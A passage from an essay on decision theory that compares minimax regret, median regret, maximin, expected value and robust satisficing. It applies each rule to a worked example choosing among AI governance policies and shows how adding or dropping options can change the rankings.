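A lost opportunity does not have to count in full forever. Halpern and Leung suggest multiplying the regret measured against each option by a weight, which could be higher for opportunities lost recently. Suppose the legislature rules out licensing and the analyst gives it a weight *w*. The largest regret for voluntary standards is then 20*w* or 12, whichever is greater, and the largest regret for the slowdown stays at 15. The government keeps the slowdown while *w* is above 0.75 and switches to voluntary standards when *w* falls below that.

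### Does the argument cover options that never existed?

The reason for keeping a lost option in the benchmark is to protect a plan that the decision maker made when the option was available. A perfect pause was never available, so a plan made with it in the benchmark was mistaken from the beginning. Keeping the pause there would also prevent some changes of mind, but only by preserving that mistake. If the government later discovers that the pause was never possible, it has learned something new, and Halpern and Leung's guarantee doesn't cover that case.

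Some pauses might become lost opportunities. Suppose the United States and China could have negotiated a verifiable halt in 2026, but by 2030 too many chips are hidden for inspectors to find. An American government in 2030 could reasonably keep the missed negotiation in its benchmark if it regards itself as continuing the previous government's plans. But it lost only the chance to *attempt* a halt. On the earlier figures, an attempt with a 20 per cent chance of success had an expected payoff of 25.6 if AI is hard to control. That is less than licensing's 30, so including the attempt wouldn't raise the benchmark.

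A decision maker's own later choices can also prevent it from carrying out a plan. A student who knows that she will play again tomorrow can't choose "play, then study", and a government can't choose a ten-year pause if it expects its successor to end the pause after four years. In Hayashi's models, people who foresee such changes measure regret only against plans they would carry through. Halpern and Leung say that someone who still counts the other plans is sophisticated enough to foresee her change of mind, but not to ignore what she can't make herself do. Under Hayashi's approach, the government would set its benchmark using the payoff of the four-year pause it expects.

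## What can an analyst do instead, and at what cost?

Removing the perfect pause from the list doesn't make minimax-regret rankings stable, because adding or removing a feasible option can also change how the others rank. An analyst concerned about this has to either disclose that the ranking depends on which options are listed or use a different rule.

*Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues) breaks rules of this kind into three steps. The analyst converts each policy's payoffs into whatever the rule compares, decides which scenarios count, and combines the results into one score. Under minimax regret, the rest of the menu affects the scores at the first step, when the analyst subtracts each payoff from the benchmark. To remedy this, the analyst can replace the benchmark or skip the subtraction. The analyst can also average across scenarios in the third step, which cancels the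 benchmark out of the comparison between policies.

### Keep the rule and publish what it depends on

The easiest change is to print the menu of options, which option sets each benchmark, and the switching values next to the recommendation. This takes two lines for the three realistic policies, and readers can then check any new proposal themselves against the switching values of 52 and 95.

Wiest, Nolzen and colleagues (2025) publish something close to this in *Low-regret Strategies for Energy Systems Planning in a Highly Uncertain Future*. They compare ways for Switzerland to use its wood, manure and other biomass across 1,000 scenarios, and report how often each strategy is best. A strategy that turns biomass into fuels and chemicals is best in 26.2 per cent of scenarios, and a hydrogen strategy in 11.7 per cent. Continuing current practice is never best, so readers can tell that it never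 sets the benchmark and that dropping it would not change the other strategies' regrets.

Disclosure doesn't remove the dependence. A company can still submit a losing proposal to help a rival of the current favourite, although it has to do so in public.

### Measure from a fixed reference

Some of the rules that McPhail and colleagues review compare each policy with a fixed baseline instead of the best option in each scenario, and score the policy by its largest shortfall from that baseline. Since the score depends only on the policy's own payoffs and the baseline, adding an option can't change the order of the others, so both versions of IIA hold.

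Current policy is an obvious but poor baseline for this rule, because it ranks first unless some other policy beats it in every scenario. Suppose the government now relies on voluntary standards. Measured against that baseline, standards have a shortfall of 0 in both scenarios, compared with 15 for the slowdown and 30 for licensing, so standards rank first. If licensing were current policy, it would rank first, with the slowdown at 8 and standards at 20. The slowdown would also rank first if it were current policy.

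An analyst can avoid this by measuring each policy's shortfall from a stated target. Suppose the government aims for 40 if AI is hard to control and 80 if it is easy. The largest shortfalls are 18 for the slowdown, 20 for licensing and 30 for voluntary standards. Adding the perfect pause or frictionless deployment changes none of these figures, and neither ranks first.

The dispute now shifts to the choice of targets. Raising the hard target from 40 to 43 puts licensing first, at 20 against 21 for the slowdown. The earlier test for two policies works for any reference, so the order depends only on the difference between the two targets. A difference below 38 favours licensing, and one above 65 favours voluntary standards. Using the same target in both scenarios gives the maximin order, as the flawless treaty did. A target that a legislature adopted before anyone compared the policies would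 be harder to rig than one an analyst picks during the comparison.

### Compare with the median option

Anderson and Zachary define a variant called *median regret*, in which a policy's regret in a scenario is the median payoff on the menu minus the policy's own payoff. With an even number of options, the median is the average of the middle two payoffs. Regret is negative when a policy beats the median. The rule suits a planner who expects critics to compare the outcome with what an ordinary choice would have achieved.

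On the realistic menu, the medians are 22 and 75. Both belong to the slowdown, so its largest regret is 0.

| Policy | Realistic menu | Perfect pause added | Frictionless deployment added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standards | 12 | 16 | **6** |
| Strict national licensing | 15 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| Conditional slowdown | **0** | **4** | 7.5 |

Adding only the ideal pause moves the medians to 26 and 67.5. The slowdown still ranks first, but licensing moves ahead of voluntary standards into second place. Adding only ideal deployment moves the medians to 16 and 82.5, and voluntary standards rank first. If the analyst adds both ideal options, the medians return to 22 and 75 and the slowdown ranks first again, whereas licensing ranks first under ordinary minimax regret.

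Under median regret, the size of an added payoff hardly matters. A pause worth 8,000 in the hard scenario would move the median as far as one worth 80, so no single addition can put licensing ahead of the slowdown, however extreme its payoffs. Anderson and Zachary point out that their recipe for making a chosen policy win fails for median regret, and they suggest this rule to planners worried about gaming. The recipe still works if regret is measured from the *mean* payoff, and in the AI example, adding the perfect pause is enough to make licensing win under that rule.

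But median regret depends on the number of options, a weakness that minimax regret doesn't have. If an analyst adds two versions of the perfect pause instead of one, the medians become 30 and 60. These are licensing's payoffs, so licensing wins with a regret of 0. Under minimax regret, the second version would have made no difference.

Adding a bad option can also change a median-regret ranking. *Maximin Safety* uses the term *independence of dominated alternatives* for the property that adding an option worse than an existing one in every scenario doesn't change how the existing options compare. In its example, a choice shouldn't depend on whether you could also burn a $10 bill. Minimax regret has this property, but median regret doesn't. Suppose the analyst adds a clumsier version of voluntary standards, worth 9 and 89 instead of 10 and 90. The medians become 16 and 82, and voluntary standards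 overtake the slowdown, with a median regret of 6 against 7. An industry group could get that result without inventing an infeasible ideal option, by submitting a slightly worse version of its favourite policy alongside the original.

I would not call this a repair, and neither quite do Anderson and Zachary, who say only that it "may have some advantages".

### Look only at the worst payoff

Maximin satisfies both versions of IIA, and in the AI example it picks licensing with or without the ideal options.

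The drawback of maximin is that it ignores almost everything except each policy's worst outcome. If voluntary standards were worth 9,000 instead of 90 when AI is easy to control, maximin would still pick licensing, because standards are worth only 10 when AI is hard to control. Anderson and Zachary show that the rule amounts to maximizing expected utility with unlimited aversion to risk, so the worst scenario determines the choice however small its probability, as long as it isn't zero. A government can protect against bad outcomes with less extreme risk aversion, but it then needs probabilities for the scenarios.

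### Use expected value over a range of probabilities

Let *p* again be the chance that AI is hard to control. A policy's expected payoff depends only on *p* and its own two payoffs, so adding an option can't change the order of the others at a given *p*. Ranking policies by expected regret gives the same order, because the benchmarks are the same for every policy.

As before, of the three feasible options, voluntary standards do best when *p* is below about 0.56, the slowdown from there to about 0.65, and licensing above that. An ideal option can still rank first. At *p* = 0.6, for example, the perfect pause scores 54 and the slowdown 43.2. But removing the pause doesn't change the order of the other three, and the slowdown is still the best of them, so the analyst can screen for feasibility after comparing the options.

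Ranking options by average regret instead of largest regret can change their order considerably. Of the five biomass strategies that Wiest and colleagues derive, hydrogen ranks second by largest regret but last by average regret. Its average regret is 186 million Swiss francs a year, compared with 39 million for the top-ranked strategy.

An analyst can also build risk aversion into expected value by giving each extra point of payoff less weight than the one before, for example by averaging the square roots of the payoffs. At *p* = 0.5 this gives 6.68 for the slowdown, 6.61 for licensing and 6.32 for voluntary standards, and the slowdown is the best of the three for any *p* between about 0.35 and 0.54. A government that likes the slowdown because it is a compromise can therefore justify it without using minimax regret, but it has to defend the square root, which would be hard if the payoffs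 already measured everything the government cares about.

Robust Bayesian analysis compares expected values under many sets of probabilities. Dent and colleagues recommended it for Britain's energy networks partly because the possible futures are fairly well understood and the possible decisions are limited. AI policy fits neither description well. They say that for harder cases it may be enough to put bounds on the probabilities.

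Suppose advisers agree only that *p* lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Each of the three policies is best somewhere in that range, so the analyst needs a further rule to pick one. Anderson and Zachary's robust version of minimax regret picks the policy whose largest *expected* regret across the range is smallest. The largest expected regret is 12.9 for the slowdown, 14 for voluntary standards and 21 for licensing. Adding the perfect pause raises these figures to 45.1 for the slowdown, 49 for standards and 44 for licensing, while the pause itself has 52.5. The recommendation moves from the slowdown to licensing, as it did without probabilities.

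*Choice Structures in Games* describes a similar case. A player who minimizes regret believes the probability of her opponent's move is between 0.25 and 1, and is indifferent between three of her four actions. When one of those three becomes unavailable, she strictly prefers one of the remaining two. The benchmark cancels only when a single probability applies to every policy, because with a range, each policy can have its largest expected regret at a different probability.

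An analyst can avoid this by comparing each policy's lowest expected payoff in the range, a rule that Halpern and Leung classify as independent of the menu. On the range from 0.3 to 0.7, licensing has the highest minimum at 39, compared with 37.9 for the slowdown and 34 for voluntary standards. This rule is a milder form of maximin, and it lets the most pessimistic adviser decide. Alternatively, the analyst can show the government which policy is best at each *p* instead of picking a winner by formula.

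*Energy system planning using minimax regret*, a set of energy workshop slides by Anderson and Zachary (2022), also uses bounded probabilities, but for a different purpose. Its electricity example groups 40 scenarios into five families and requires each variant to be no more likely than its parent scenario and at least a tenth as likely. The recommended capacity falls only slightly, from 47.79 to 47.65 gigawatts, but it no longer depends on two extreme scenarios alone. In the published version of their paper, Anderson and Zachary propose such structured scenarios to reduce the influence of a few extremes, not to fix the failure of IIA.

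### Count the cases in which a policy is good enough

*Robust satisficing* means choosing the policy that is good enough in the widest range of cases. Researchers at RAND promote it as part of robust decision making, the simulation method described earlier. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) assess it philosophically in *Tough enough?*, with long-term risks such as AI in mind.

In the AI example, the rule could count a policy as good enough at a given *p* if its expected payoff is at least 45. The slowdown meets this threshold for 56.6 per cent of the values of *p* between 0 and 1, voluntary standards for 56.3 per cent and licensing for 50 per cent. Neither ideal option changes these shares or beats the slowdown. But the result depends heavily on the threshold, since voluntary standards come first if it is 50 and licensing comes first if it is 40.

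Mogensen and Thorstad ask why an analyst should count the cases in which a policy is good enough instead of those in which it is best. They treat each probability as a voter. Counting the cases in which a policy is best then resembles an ordinary election, in which similar candidates split the vote. In the AI example, voluntary standards are best for 56 per cent of the values of *p*, licensing for 35 per cent and the slowdown for 10 per cent. Suppose the analyst adds a slightly stricter version of the standards, worth 14 and 88. The two versions are then best for 33 and 29 per cent of the values, so licensing wins with 35 per cent.

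Counting the cases in which a policy is good enough resembles *approval voting*, in which people may vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Two versions of the standards can then both pass without lowering each other's count. Mogensen and Thorstad think this matters especially for policy, because an analyst can divide any policy into as many versions as she likes.

The protection depends on a fixed threshold. RAND's researchers usually define "good enough" as having a small regret, which makes the result depend on the menu again. Suppose a policy passes in a scenario if it comes within 15 points of the best option there. On the realistic menu, the slowdown passes in both scenarios and the other two policies pass in one each. Adding the perfect pause makes the slowdown fail in the hard scenario, so it only ties with voluntary standards. Adding frictionless deployment as well makes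 it fail in the easy scenario, where voluntary standards still pass. Among the realistic policies, the slowdown has dropped from first to a tie with licensing for last.

RAND's researchers defend regret by arguing that officials want choices that won't look foolish later beside the available alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad give more weight to avoiding spoilers, and they have a second argument for an absolute threshold. If the planet became uninhabitable, people would call it a catastrophe even if they learned that nothing could have prevented it, in which case the regret would be zero. A government worried about losing control of AI has the same reason to set an absolute threshold.

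Mogensen and Thorstad are less sure that the rule avoids using probabilities. Counting cases requires a way to measure how many there are, and giving every scenario equal weight looks like giving it equal probability. If an analyst split the hard scenario into two, one with fast progress and one with slow, it would count twice. They see a possible reply when the cases are probabilities, since perhaps no single one is correct, but find the objection harder to answer when the cases are scenarios, exactly one of which will happen. They also accept that another voting method might do better than approval voting.

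### Choosing among the remedies

The table gives the best of the three realistic policies under each rule, and what an analyst who uses the rule has to defend.

| Rule | Realistic menu | Pause added | Deployment added | What needs defending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret with disclosure | Slowdown | Licensing | Standards | Each option that sets a benchmark |
| Shortfall from targets of 40 and 80 | Slowdown | Slowdown | Slowdown | The targets |
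| Median regret | Slowdown | Slowdown | Standards | How many options are on the list, and which |
| Maximin | Licensing | Licensing | Licensing | Ignoring all but the worst payoff |
| Expected value at *p* = 0.5 | Standards | Standards | Standards | The probability |
| Robust satisficing, threshold 45 | Slowdown | Slowdown | Slowdown | The threshold and the equal weights |

Four of the rules give the same answer in all three columns, but between them they recommend all three policies. Requiring a rule to satisfy IIA therefore doesn't settle what the government should do, and an analyst who chose the rule after seeing this table could rig the result as easily as one who chose the menu. The analyst should fix the rule, and any numbers it needs, before anyone works out the payoffs.

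*How robust is a robust policy?* compares five rules on a plan for Europe's energy system and argues for using several, and especially for reporting average performance separately from how much it varies. At *p* = 0.5, moving from voluntary standards to the slowdown lowers the average payoff from 50 to 48.5 and narrows the gap between the payoffs in the two scenarios from 80 points to 53. Adding or removing other options changes neither comparison.

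For AI policy, the most useful starting point is probably the expected payoff of each policy at every *p*. People then need to agree only on where *p* lies relative to 0.56 and 0.65, and adding an ideal option to the graph doesn't move the other policies' lines. A government that also fears catastrophe can add a floor, or minimum payoff. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that being good enough could be a minimum requirement, with some other rule choosing among the policies that meet it. A floor of 20 in each scenario rules out voluntary standards, the perfect pause and frictionless deployment. The government then adopts the slowdown if it puts *p* below 0.65 and licensing if it puts *p* higher. The floor needs as much justification as the probability, because a floor of 25 would also rule out the slowdown.
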